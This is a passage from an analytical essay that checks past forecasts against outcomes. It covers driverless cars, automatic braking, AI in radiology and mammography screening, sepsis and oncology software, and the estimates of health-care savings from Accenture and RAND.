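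The delay matters less for RAND's comparison between policies, because the case for allowing a car that is slightly safer than human drivers is much the same in 2030 as it was in 2020. But the comparison assumed that the cars would be ready and that regulators would decide when to allow their sale. In practice, the main obstacle was making a car that could drive safely without a human, and relaxing the standard for sale would not have solved that problem.

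Waymo also introduced its cars to the public in a way that neither policy describes. Its cars are already in the range RAND treated as nearly perfect, at least for injury crashes, but the company runs them only in places it has prepared. Its steady reduction in injury crashes shows little sign of the rapid learning in RAND's model, though expanding into new cities may have hidden some improvement.

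Kalra herself did not recommend allowing self-driving cars as soon as they beat the average driver. She warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and thought the right answer probably lay between the two policies. Cruise's collapse after the 2023 San Francisco crash came close to what she feared, though it stopped only one company.

### Road deaths since 2013

Forecasts of lives saved can be checked against the national death count. The table uses NHTSA's yearly figures and, for 2026, the estimate in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026).

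| Period | Deaths on US roads | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | about 32,900 | – |
| 2014 | 32,744 | 1.08 |
| 2016 | 37,806 | 1.19 |
| 2019 | 36,355 | 1.11 |
| 2021 | 43,230 | 1.38 |
| 2023 | 41,025 | 1.26 |
| 2025 | 36,640 | 1.10 |
| January–June 2026 | 16,750 | 1.02 |

US road deaths rose by 32 per cent between 2014 and 2021, when many forecasters had expected driverless cars to arrive. We can learn almost nothing about the technology from this rise. Yearly deaths had already increased by more than 5,000 by 2016, before anyone could hail a driverless taxi. In 2020, TRIP notes, Americans drove 11 per cent fewer miles, but deaths rose by 7 per cent. The death rate per mile therefore rose by 21 per cent in one year, far too fast for any change in the country's cars to explain.

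Driverless cars also explain very little of the fall in yearly road deaths, which was almost 6,600 between 2021 and 2025. They now cover about 0.007 per cent of the miles driven in America. At this level of use, they would prevent three to five deaths a year if they never killed anyone, depending on whether the comparison is with the death rate on all roads or on the city streets where they mostly drive.

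The effect on injuries is similarly small. The United States has about 2.2 million crashes a year that injure or kill someone, according to the Eno study. Waymo estimates that it has avoided 841 injury crashes over several years, or about one for every 2,600 of the crashes in a single year. This is a real benefit for the people who escaped injury, but it is much too small to see in national statistics.

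Better medical care can reduce road deaths without preventing crashes. NHTSA is funding programmes that let ambulance crews give patients blood before they reach hospital, and cites research in which this cut deaths among those with severe bleeding by 37 per cent. Researchers therefore have to compare similar vehicles with and without a car technology to isolate its effect.

### Automatic braking as a contrast

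Researchers have made this comparison for automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes if the driver does not react to an obstacle ahead. In March 2016, 20 carmakers that sold nearly all new cars in the United States promised IIHS and NHTSA to make the system standard on almost all their light vehicles by September 2022. IIHS expected the pledge to achieve this three years sooner than regulation could, and estimated it would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries by 2025. It later raised the estimate to 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries.

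All 20 companies had met the pledge for light vehicles by the end of 2023, so the adoption forecast was accurate to within about a year. The best IHS forecast for driverless cars was off by a factor of 29. Carmakers were already selling the feature in 2016, it worked on ordinary roads without special maps, and the companies that made the pledge controlled what went into their cars.

The effect per use is also well established. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without the system in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (2017). Cars with both a warning and automatic braking had 50 per cent fewer crashes into the vehicle in front, and 56 per cent fewer such crashes with injuries. A later MITRE analysis of carmakers' data found a 49 per cent reduction, and newer systems did somewhat better than older ones.

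Nobody can count the 42,000 crashes directly, because they are the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the pledge. IIHS assumed that regulation would have arrived three years later. NHTSA did not issue its rule until 2024 and gave carmakers until September 2029 to comply, though the rule also demanded better performance than the pledge had. On this evidence, the pledge brought automatic braking forward by more than IIHS assumed, so the IIHS estimate was too low. But if carmakers would have fitted the system anyway to satisfy buyers and win good safety ratings, the estimate was too high. Either way, the forecast was modest, since 42,000 crashes over several years is less than 1 per cent of the roughly 5.5 million that the United States has in a single year.

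In its 2019 report, SMMT made a bolder forecast for the same technology. It expected all collisions in major markets, including Europe and North America, to fall by 15 per cent within ten years of Europe requiring automatic braking, which it thought would happen between 2021 and 2025. The forecast cannot be scored before 2031, but the measured effects suggest that it is near the upper limit of what is achievable. Rear-end crashes make up roughly three in ten American crashes, so halving them would cut the total by about 15 per cent, but only once almost every car on the road had the system. Ten years after a requirement for new cars, many older cars without it will still be in use. Preventing other kinds of crash could make up some of the difference. Versions that detect pedestrians have reduced pedestrian crashes by about a quarter, though Cicchino found no such benefit on unlit roads at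 night.

More automation has not so far made driving safer when a human remains responsible. In 2024 IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, studied Nissan and BMW cars with partial automation, or Level 2 systems. They found no convincing evidence that these systems prevented crashes beyond what automatic braking and similar features already did. One likely reason is that automatic braking acts when a driver has stopped paying attention, whereas a Level 2 system gives drivers less to do but still needs them to pay attention. People also tend to use these systems on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile to prevent. A forecast could therefore be right about how many Level 2 cars would be on the road and still overstate the lives saved, if it assumed that more automation made each car safer.

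## Scoring the forecasts for AI diagnosis and radiologists

In medicine, as in a Level 2 car, a person usually stays responsible for the result, so software helps a patient only if it changes what a doctor does. Two prominent forecasts from 2016 described in detail how accurate medical AI would become, but included much less about how doctors would use it.

### Hinton's remark

In late 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto, "People should stop training radiologists now." Radiologists are the doctors who interpret medical images. *Is the Singularity Near*, an essay on a website that teaches MRI, quotes him more fully. Hinton called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists in five years' time, then allowed that it might take ten. He added that there were already plenty of radiologists.

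In his remark, Hinton forecast that AI would read images better than radiologists by 2021, or by 2026 at the latest, and implied that hospitals would need fewer radiologists. The part people quote most, that training should stop, is a recommendation. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, draws the same distinction and notes that only the forecast about images lay within Hinton's expertise.

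Both of Hinton's dates have now passed, the second only this autumn. Whether AI reads images better than radiologists depends on how many kinds of image are counted. It has matched or beaten them on some individual tasks. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies of past breast X-rays in which AI was as accurate as radiologists, and sometimes more so.

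The forecast was too early for the full range of a radiologist's reading. Gans, drawing on an article by Deena Mousa, explains that most radiology models look for one finding in one type of image, such as nodules in a chest scan. A radiologist would need dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. Even an excellent nodule model will miss a broken rib in the same scan if nobody trained it to look for one.

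### Obermeyer and Emanuel's dated claims

The physicians Ziad Obermeyer and Ezekiel Emanuel published a more careful forecast, *Predicting the Future*, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in September 2016. They expected machine learning to disrupt three areas at different speeds.

| Area | What they expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| Prognosis | Algorithms that predict a patient's future come into use | Within 5 years; proof would take several more |
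| Radiology and pathology | Machines become more accurate than doctors and displace much of their work | "years, not decades" |
| Diagnosis | Algorithms list possible diagnoses, suggest useful tests and reduce unnecessary ones | Over the next decade |

The forecast about prognosis was right that AI would come into use. By 2021 hundreds of American hospitals had software that predicted which patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, though its accuracy turned out to be poor.

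"Years, not decades" is harder to score. A strict reader could set the limit at ten years, which ended in September 2026, while a lenient one could wait until 2036. Obermeyer and Emanuel also wrote that machine accuracy would "soon" exceed that of humans. If "soon" means one to five years, as in Mullins's study of old forecasts, the deadline was 2021, and the forecast came true for some kinds of image at most. Their claim about mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer, was better supported. They wrote that algorithms could already replace the second of the two radiologists who read each mammogram, and a Swedish trial has since tested a similar arrangement on a large scale.

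### Why the number of radiologists rose

American hospitals employ more radiologists than a decade ago and struggle to hire enough. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites the economist Christoph Herpfer's estimate that the number of active radiologists has grown by about 10 per cent in ten years. In May 2026, 1,470 of the 7,469 job postings had been open for more than 60 days. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, according to Gans. OODA Loop's *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* mentions an American College of Radiology study that projects steady workforce growth through 2055.

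Radiologists' pay averaged $571,000 in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year. Gans gives a lower average of $520,000, presumably from another survey, and says this was over 48 per cent more than in 2015. American prices rose by more than a third over that decade, so the increase in real terms was closer to a tenth.

The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had about 260 radiologists in 2016 and more than 400 by 2025, a rise of 55 per cent. Its radiology department uses more than 250 AI models, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. The national figure is better evidence than this popular example, because one hospital group can grow by drawing patients and staff from others.

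A growing workforce does not prove that AI saves no work. The number of radiologists a country needs depends on both the number of scans and the work per scan:

radiologists needed = scans × hours of work per scan ÷ hours each radiologist works

Gans estimates that diagnosis takes about a third of a radiologist's time. The rest goes to overseeing scans, talking to other doctors, teaching and similar work. If AI halved the time spent on diagnosis, each scan would take five-sixths as much work as before. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that American caseloads rose by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025. With that many more scans, hospitals would still need about 4 per cent more radiologists (1.25 × 5/6 ≈ 1.04).

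Hinton has given much the same explanation. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, and he now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most images together. In a 2026 interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, he added that cheaper reading leads to more scans. He also admitted that his idea of the job came from a former student who became a radiologist, disliked dealing with people and only interpreted scans. The radiologist John Mongan, quoted in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy*, thinks that these forecasters "understood computer vision but didn't really understand radiology".

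In the 2026 interview, Hinton remembered predicting that radiologists would stop reading scans within about five years. That forecast about the use of AI was plainly wrong. The 2016 transcript contains a forecast about AI's accuracy, which did better. People who quote the remark often merge the two forecasts, as Hinton now does.

Following his advice to stop training radiologists would have done damage. American radiologists train for five or six years, so if hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2017, the supply of new radiologists would have started to dry up in about 2022. Assuming 1,100 training places a year, slightly fewer than in 2025, the country's shortage of radiologists would now be larger by about 5,500. The advice was unwise even for someone who thought the forecast was probably right, because hospitals could have cut training later if AI had succeeded but could not have quickly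 replaced the missing doctors if it had failed.

### Where AI did replace radiologists

In *AI Didn’t Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One*, Gong, Li and Liu (2026) describe how the number of radiologists at iKang, a Chinese company with more than 150 check-up centres, fell from about 400 to 160. An iKang branch used to have two radiologists on average, who divided the CT scans and X-rays between them and searched each one from scratch. The company began testing AI in a few places in 2021 and introduced it everywhere in 2025.

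iKang's branches now upload each scan, and the AI marks suspicious areas. A radiologist checks the marks, looks over the rest of the scan and makes the final judgement. iKang estimates that this cut reading time by about half. It then moved most of the reading to 16 regional centres, so a specialist in Xi'an, for example, can read scans from the smaller city of Yinchuan. The company mostly kept its more experienced radiologists. It raised their basic pay, added bonuses for extra reading and penalised errors found in spot checks.

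iKang still reads about 8 million images a year, now with 160 radiologists, so the average per radiologist has risen from 20,000 to 50,000. Halving the reading time would explain a doubling of that average, which would have left 200 radiologists. The further reduction to 160 must have come from the other changes, such as sharing work between branches and paying for extra reading.

iKang says that radiologists now miss fewer findings and that complaints have roughly halved, though from a small number. Because the company changed its staff, pay and organisation along with the software, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from AI.

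iKang's work differs from that of an American hospital in ways that made the cuts easier. Its customers are mostly employees having a yearly check-up, and its radiologists spent nearly all their time reading routine images. Employers buy these check-ups in bulk, which probably explains why cheaper reading did not lead to more scans. iKang also owns its branches, so it could redistribute the work and keep the savings. And it pays for a customer's first specialist appointment after a suspicious finding, which gives it a reason to avoid false alarms.

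American law and payment rules matter too, but less than they might seem to. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. iKang's radiologists also do the final read, so a similar rule would not have prevented its cuts, though it would have stopped iKang from removing the last 160 radiologists. China has legal limits as well, and some iKang branches kept a radiologist on site to meet local requirements.

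### What the mammography studies found

Patient outcomes are a better test of benefit, and breast screening has some of the strongest evidence on them. In Europe, two radiologists usually read each mammogram independently. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

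Early results showed that AI support found more cancers and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the final results in January 2026. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find but that were diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

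| Result in MASAI | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers were 12 per cent less common with AI, but chance could explain the difference, because the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20 per cent, and they succeeded. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* made the stronger claim that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years.

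The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it needs care as well. Sensitivity counts the cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus the interval cancers:

sensitivity with AI = 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%

If AI had not reduced interval cancers at all, the same calculation would give 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.76), or 78 per cent, so most of the improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening. Finding a cancer earlier helps a woman if earlier treatment improves her chances, but some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed her, and finding those is overdiagnosis. For every 1,000 women, AI helped to find 1.4 more cancers at screening, while only 0.2 fewer appeared between screenings. The next screening would have found many of the other extra cancers, and some might never have caused harm.

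There are also signs of benefit. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel notes that most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumors that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Women in the AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large interval cancers. It is still unknown whether fewer women will die, because the trial compared cancers, not deaths.

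Germany's PRAIM study was larger but not randomised, because radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each mammogram. Eisemann and colleagues, some of whom worked for the software's maker, Vara, analysed the screening of 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. They estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6 per cent (confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8 per cent). Radiologists also called back slightly fewer women for further tests when they used the AI.

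That result depends on a statistical adjustment, without which the rates were 6.4 and 6.0, a difference of about 8 per cent. Radiologists had tended to use AI for mammograms that looked normal, so the two groups differed. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this by giving more weight to comparable cases, and a check for remaining bias found almost none. Still, more than half of the extra cancers were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some never do. The increase in invasive cancers was 7.8 per cent, which could be due to chance.

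Better software may not solve this problem by itself. A Norwegian study of past mammograms compared two versions of the same AI model. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found, up from 87.1 per cent, but these are the cancers where AI has the least to add. The share stayed at about 45 per cent for interval cancers, which radiologists had not found.

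### Sepsis alerts and Watson for Oncology

Obermeyer and Emanuel warned in 2016 that a model can look accurate on the data its developers used and then fail elsewhere. They called for tests on patients from other places or periods. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, sold a sepsis model to hundreds of hospitals before outsiders had published a large test of that kind.

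In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. They measured how often the model gave a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent. Epic had reported 76 to 83 per cent, but Wong and colleagues found 63 per cent.

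Epic's sepsis model was in wide use before it was clear whether it worked. At the alert level researchers tested, it flagged 6,971 hospital stays, 18 per cent of the total, and still missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Only 183 alerts identified patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, so a hospital would have had to investigate about 38 alerts for each patient whose care the model might have improved. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it.

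IBM and the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York developed Watson for Oncology to recommend cancer treatments, and IBM sold it to hospitals in several countries. Ross and Swetlitz (2018) reported in the health news outlet *STAT* that internal IBM documents described some of the system's recommendations as "unsafe and incorrect". Specialists had trained it largely on invented patients. The best-known bad recommendation, to give a severely bleeding patient a drug that can cause bleeding, also concerned an invented case.

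The most favourable evidence for IBM's Watson was how often it agreed with doctors. Somashekhar and colleagues (2018) found that its advice matched that of a panel of specialists in Bengaluru for 93 per cent of 638 breast cancers. This is reassuring about safety, but it also limits the possible benefit, because the software could improve at most the other 7 per cent of decisions, and only where it was right and the specialists were wrong. It could have helped more in hospitals without specialists, but the study did not test that. IBM sold most of its health-data business in 2022.

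### Very hard cases

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a system called MAI-DxO, in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. The system correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians correctly diagnosed 36 per cent with textbooks and online references, and 22 per cent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians scored 47 per cent.

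The result supports Obermeyer and Emanuel's forecast about diagnosis, the part they expected to take longest. They thought progress would be slow because useful information sat in free-text notes that algorithms could not easily read, and because developers would have to build a separate model for each disease. Large language models overcame both obstacles, since they read ordinary text and one model can consider thousands of diseases. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that much of the system's accuracy came from the underlying models, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best.

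A higher score on simulated cases does not by itself show that patients would be healthier. The physicians were generalists working alone, whereas a hospital would normally send such complex cases to specialists or a team. The cases also have known answers, and journals tend to choose unusual ones, while real patients often have common illnesses or recover before anyone finds the cause.

Even in the emergency cases, where the gap is 33 percentage points, much of the AI's advantage could fail to benefit patients. Suppose 1,000 people come to an emergency department and the AI correctly diagnoses 330 more of them than a doctor working alone would. The other shares in this example are invented.

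| Stage | Patients |
|---|---|
| Extra correct diagnoses by the AI | 330 |
| Hospital would not have found the answer in time anyway | 110 |
| The right diagnosis would change the treatment | 55 |
| The doctor accepts the AI's diagnosis | 40 |
| The new treatment works better than the old one | 20 |

Twenty patients would benefit, or 2 per cent of those who came in. That would still be valuable, but it is far less than 33 per cent, and the hospital would have to subtract from the 20 any patients whose doctor dropped a correct diagnosis because the AI disagreed.

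### From accuracy to better health

Between an accurate program and a healthier patient lie several steps, each of which can fail:

accuracy on one task → regulatory clearance → purchase → payment → use → changed decision → better outcome

According to Gans, clearance can slow improvement as well as entry, because American developers need new approval when they retrain a model. A hospital that buys the software then has to recover its cost. Insurers are wary of covering fully automated diagnosis, since one faulty model could harm many patients at once. Hospitals can complete these steps in a different order, as they did when they bought and used the Epic model before outsiders had checked its accuracy.

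PRAIM gives unusually detailed figures on how often AI changed radiologists' decisions. The software showed an alert when a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the AI found it highly suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, fewer than half. After further discussion, they called back 541 women and found cancer in 204. Some of the rejected alerts were surely false alarms, but these figures don't show how many were cancers. Nina Kottler, a radiology executive quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology*, says the difficulty is getting radiologists to accept the AI when it is right and dismiss it when it is wrong.

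Hinton based his forecast of the number of radiologists on accuracy, leaving out regulatory clearance, payment and use, and assumed that demand for scans would stay the same. Obermeyer and Emanuel gave more thought to validation, but for radiology they relied on the patient-safety movement to push hospitals towards algorithms and did not say who would pay or who would be responsible for mistakes. They also hoped that better survival estimates would transform care planning for seriously ill patients. That requires a doctor to raise the subject and a patient to want to discuss it, and neither depends on the algorithm's accuracy.

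Microsoft's next study will take place at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, the hospital whose records supplied the emergency cases. Patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. This will test accuracy on real patients, which is harder than a simulation. To measure benefit, researchers would have to let the AI's advice influence some patients' care and compare their health with that of patients treated without it.

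## Scoring the forecasts of savings in health care

A tool that improves care saves money only if somebody then pays for fewer hours, tests or hospital days, and most forecasts of AI's savings in medicine did not explain who that would be. The best known forecast, Accenture's estimate that AI could save US health care $150 billion a year by 2026, has now reached its target year.

### Accenture's ten uses

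The ten uses add up to $148 billion, which Accenture rounded up. Preliminary diagnosis and image diagnosis make up only $8 billion of this, so the total hardly depended on whether AI could read scans better than doctors.

The 2017 report describes its method in one paragraph, which mentions experts' views, market trends and clinical studies but gives no calculations. *10 Promising AI Applications in Health Care* (Kalis, Collier and Fu, 2018) gives some basis for eight of the ten uses. It also uses the phrase "up to $150 billion", which turns the estimate into an upper limit.

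| Use | Yearly value | Published basis | Can it be scored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-assisted orthopaedic surgery | $40 billion | 21% shorter hospital stays | Only the effect per operation |
| Virtual nursing assistants | $20 billion | 20% of nurses' time | No, adoption is missing |
| Administrative work | $18 billion | Time spent on paperwork | Partly, from trials of AI scribes |
| Fraud detection | $17 billion | Better checks of Medicare claims | Partly, from Medicare's results |
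| Dosage errors | $16 billion | A trial in transplant patients | No |
| Connected machines | $14 billion | None | No |
| Trial recruitment | $13 billion | None | No |
| Preliminary diagnosis | $5 billion | A test on skin cancers | No |
| Image diagnosis | $3 billion | Faster matching of lung nodules | Partly, from reading times |
| Security | $2 billion | Cost per stolen record | Partly, from reported breaches |

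The largest item was probably not AI. The example in both publications is a Mazor Robotics system that plans an operation from the patient's CT scan and then guides the surgeon's instruments with a robotic arm. Neither step requires software that learns from data, and surgeons were already using robots for hip replacements in the 1990s. Kalis and colleagues add that such systems can also learn from past operations, but they do not estimate how much of the $40 billion depends on this learning.

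The $40 billion figure is also hard to explain. Suppose an operation normally keeps a patient in hospital for three days and each day costs $3,000. A 21 per cent shorter stay then saves about $1,900, and it would take 21 million operations a year to save $40 billion. Americans have well over a million hip and knee replacements a year, so even counting spinal and other operations, most of the savings would have to come from something other than shorter stays. Kalis and colleagues cite a study of 379 patients in which the Mazor system cut complications to a fifth. But saving $40 billion over 2 million operations would mean saving $20,000 on each, a large part of what the operation usually costs.

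Kim, Yoon and Park (2020) randomly assigned about 1,400 patients to robotic or conventional knee replacement. After at least ten years, they found no difference in function, complications or how long the implants lasted. Newer robots may do better, but hospitals also have to recover the price of the machine, often around $1 million.

Accenture assumed that virtual nursing assistants would save 20 per cent of nurses' time, a figure it took from the website of Sense.ly, a company that sells one. The United States employed about 2.9 million registered nurses in 2016, at an average of about $72,000, so a fifth of their time was worth roughly $42 billion. The $20 billion forecast therefore assumed that hospitals would get about half of the possible saving, or that only some of the nurses' work counted. American employers now have about 3.3 million registered nurses. The increase shows that any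 time saved has not reduced the number of nurses, though, as with radiologists, it doesn't prove that the tools save no work.

The same arithmetic reveals a mistake in the item for administrative work. The 2017 report claimed that tools such as voice transcription would save 51 per cent of nurses' working time. That would have been worth over $100 billion for nurses alone, nearly six times the $18 billion in the forecast. According to Kalis and colleagues, 51 per cent is the share of nurses' work unrelated to patient care. The report had presented that entire share as time saved.

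In 2011, Medicare began using predictive software to screen claims for fraud. It reported in 2015 that the system had identified or prevented $820 million in improper payments over three years, or about $270 million a year. Later systems have probably improved on this, but Accenture's forecast of $17 billion from fraud detection was more than 60 times as high.

Kalis and colleagues base their estimate for dosage errors on a small trial in which an AI-derived formula set the dose of an immunosuppressant after organ transplants. They do not explain how they got from a trial of one drug for a rare operation to savings of $16 billion a year. A 2005 RAND study, discussed below, had estimated that computerised prescribing would save about $4.5 billion a year by preventing harmful drug events of all kinds. Many hospitals had installed such systems by 2017, so some of the errors AI might have prevented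 were already being prevented.

Connected machines and trial recruitment together account for $27 billion of the forecast savings, and neither publication gives any basis for those estimates. The $5 billion for preliminary diagnosis was supposed to come from assessing patients before they reach an emergency department. The example given is a Stanford algorithm that matched 21 dermatologists at identifying skin cancers, but people rarely go to an emergency department about a suspicious mole.

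The forecast that image diagnosis would save $3 billion is more reasonable. If the country has about 40,000 radiologists who earn $571,000 on average and spend a third of their time on diagnosis, their diagnostic work costs about $7.6 billion a year. Saving $3 billion would mean cutting reading time by 40 per cent, slightly less than the 44 per cent cut in workload in Sweden's mammography trial. But American hospitals now employ more radiologists at higher salaries, so faster reading has not led to lower spending.

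Kalis and colleagues cite a cost of $380 per stolen record. At that rate, saving $2 billion a year on security means preventing the theft of about 5 million records a year. In 2024 an attack on the payments company Change Healthcare exposed the data of about 190 million people. The attack cost the company's owner about $3 billion that year, or $16 per person, so multiplying records by $380 greatly overstates the cost of a large breach.

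The whole forecast can't be given a log error, because Accenture did not publish its adoption rates and nobody has measured the total savings. National health spending can't be used to check the forecast either. It rose by some $350 billion in 2024, to about $5.3 trillion, and one year's growth of that size could hide a saving of $150 billion. Still, the parts of the forecast that can be checked show no sign of savings on this scale.

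The press changed this forecast too. Miliard, in *Accenture*, reported that AI would save $150 billion "over the next 10 years", which is a tenth of the original yearly figure if the savings are spread evenly. Leaf (2017), in *Where Artificial Intelligence Will Pay Off Most in Health Care*, kept the yearly figure and praised Accenture for looking beyond imaging and drug discovery, where investors were most active.

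### The market for medical AI

Accenture also reported that the health AI market would reach $6.6 billion by 2021. The number came from Frost & Sullivan (2016), which estimated revenues of $633.8 million in 2014 and expected growth of 40 per cent a year. Accenture wrote that the market would grow more than tenfold in "the next five years", but Frost & Sullivan's forecast of a tenfold rise covered seven years, from 2014 to 2021. At 40 per cent a year, a market grows only 5.4-fold in five years. Accenture printed the number in a report about American savings, though the catalogue entry for Frost & Sullivan's study, *Cognitive Computing and Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (2015), describes the study as global.

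Intel's *AI in Healthcare* cites an estimate by another firm, Research and Markets, that the global market was worth $6.1 billion in 2021. The forecast has a log error of only 0.04 against that estimate. But the $6.1 billion figure is itself a market-research estimate, and market-research firms disagree about which products count as AI.

Frost & Sullivan's later forecast suggests a larger error. Healthcare Innovation's *Artificial intelligence in healthcare to reach $6.16 by 2022* reports that the firm expected revenues of $6.16 billion in 2022, after growth of 68.55 per cent a year from 2018. That growth rate implies revenues of about $3.7 billion in 2021 and $760 million in 2018, whereas the first forecast implied $2.4 billion for 2018. If both editions cover the same products, the firm had lowered its forecast for 2021 by 45 per cent, although the headline number stayed near $6 billion.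 The later edition may cover less, since it counts only health IT products. The firm also found that uptake had been slow, with only 15 to 20 per cent of users actively using AI to change how they delivered care.

Even a perfect market forecast would reveal nothing about benefits, because the money that hospitals spend on AI is a cost to them:

net saving = money saved by using AI − money spent on AI

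The market forecast would come true if hospitals spent $6.6 billion on AI software, even if the software saved them only $5 billion and left them $1.6 billion worse off. Accenture listed its forecast savings of $150 billion under the heading "AI thinks and pays for itself", but did not subtract any spending from them. If the global market had kept growing at 40 per cent a year, it would have reached about $36 billion in 2026. Even if American buyers paid only half of that, it would be a large sum to leave out.

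ABI Research's *AI to Save Healthcare Sector US$52 Billion in 2021* (2018) forecast savings for an earlier year, although the firm found that only a few applications had reached commercial scale. If the $52 billion forecast and the $6.1 billion market estimate both cover the whole world, each dollar spent on medical AI in 2021 would have had to save about $8.50 that year. That is very hard to believe, because hospitals were still testing most of the products.

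### RAND's $81 billion

Forecasters had made similar claims about earlier health software, and two of those claims received unusually thorough reviews. *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care* (Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues, 2005), a RAND study, estimated that electronic records could eventually save the United States more than $81 billion a year. About $77 billion would come from efficiency, mainly shorter hospital stays, less paperwork for nurses and more economical use of drugs. Most of the rest would come from preventing harmful drug events.

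The RAND team collected effects from published studies, scaled them up to the country's hospitals and doctors' offices, and simulated adoption over 10 and 15 years. The $77 billion applied once 90 per cent of providers had adopted the systems. The average saving during the adoption period was $42 billion a year. Hillestad (2008) told the Senate in *The Potential Benefits and Costs of Increased Adoption of Health Information Technology* that adoption would cost about $8 billion a year, which left an average net saving of $34 billion a year over 15 years. The $81 billion figure became famous, although someone planning a budget needed the $34 billion figure.

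Hillestad and colleagues called their figures "not predictions of what will happen but of what could happen". They assumed that providers would connect their systems, use them effectively and make "appropriate changes in health care". According to Health Imaging, the study's funders included Cerner, which sold electronic records, and GE Healthcare.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Evidence on the Costs and Benefits of Health Information Technology* (2008) concluded that RAND's estimate was a poor guide to what a new law would save. One reason was that the RAND team left out results showing no savings or higher costs, on the assumption that those providers had not yet implemented their systems properly. If ten hospitals installed the same system, and six saved $2 million each, three saved nothing and one lost $2 million, the average saving would be $1 million. Counting only the six successes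 would raise the average to $2 million.

Another problem was that the RAND team compared future adoption with the 2004 level, as if no more hospitals would have bought the systems without new policies. The Congressional Budget Office expected adoption to keep growing anyway, so only the additional growth could be credited to a law.

It also questioned the savings from shorter hospital stays. RAND had assumed that a 10 per cent shorter stay would cost 10 per cent less. But if software shortens a stay by speeding up procedures, the hospital still performs and pays for the same procedures, only sooner. Some hospitals shorten stays by sending patients to nursing facilities, which moves part of the cost to those facilities. The same objections apply to the 21 per cent reduction in length of stay behind Accenture's forecast for robotic surgery.

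The way doctors were paid was probably the most important obstacle. Insurers paid most American doctors for each service, so a doctor who stopped repeating tests could lose income. Hillestad agreed that payment was a serious barrier and called it a "market failure" because providers bought the systems while insurers and patients received most of the benefit. He argued for subsidies on that basis, whereas the budget office concluded that the estimate would be too high unless the incentives changed.

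RAND's reply, *Some Concerns About the CBO Study on Evidence of HIT Costs*, objected that the Congressional Budget Office had not quantified the health and safety benefits. The office answered in *The RAND health IT study redux* (2008) that obtaining some of these benefits would take much more than wider adoption of health IT. It stood by its conclusions and was particularly concerned about how people had used the $80 billion figure in the policy debate.

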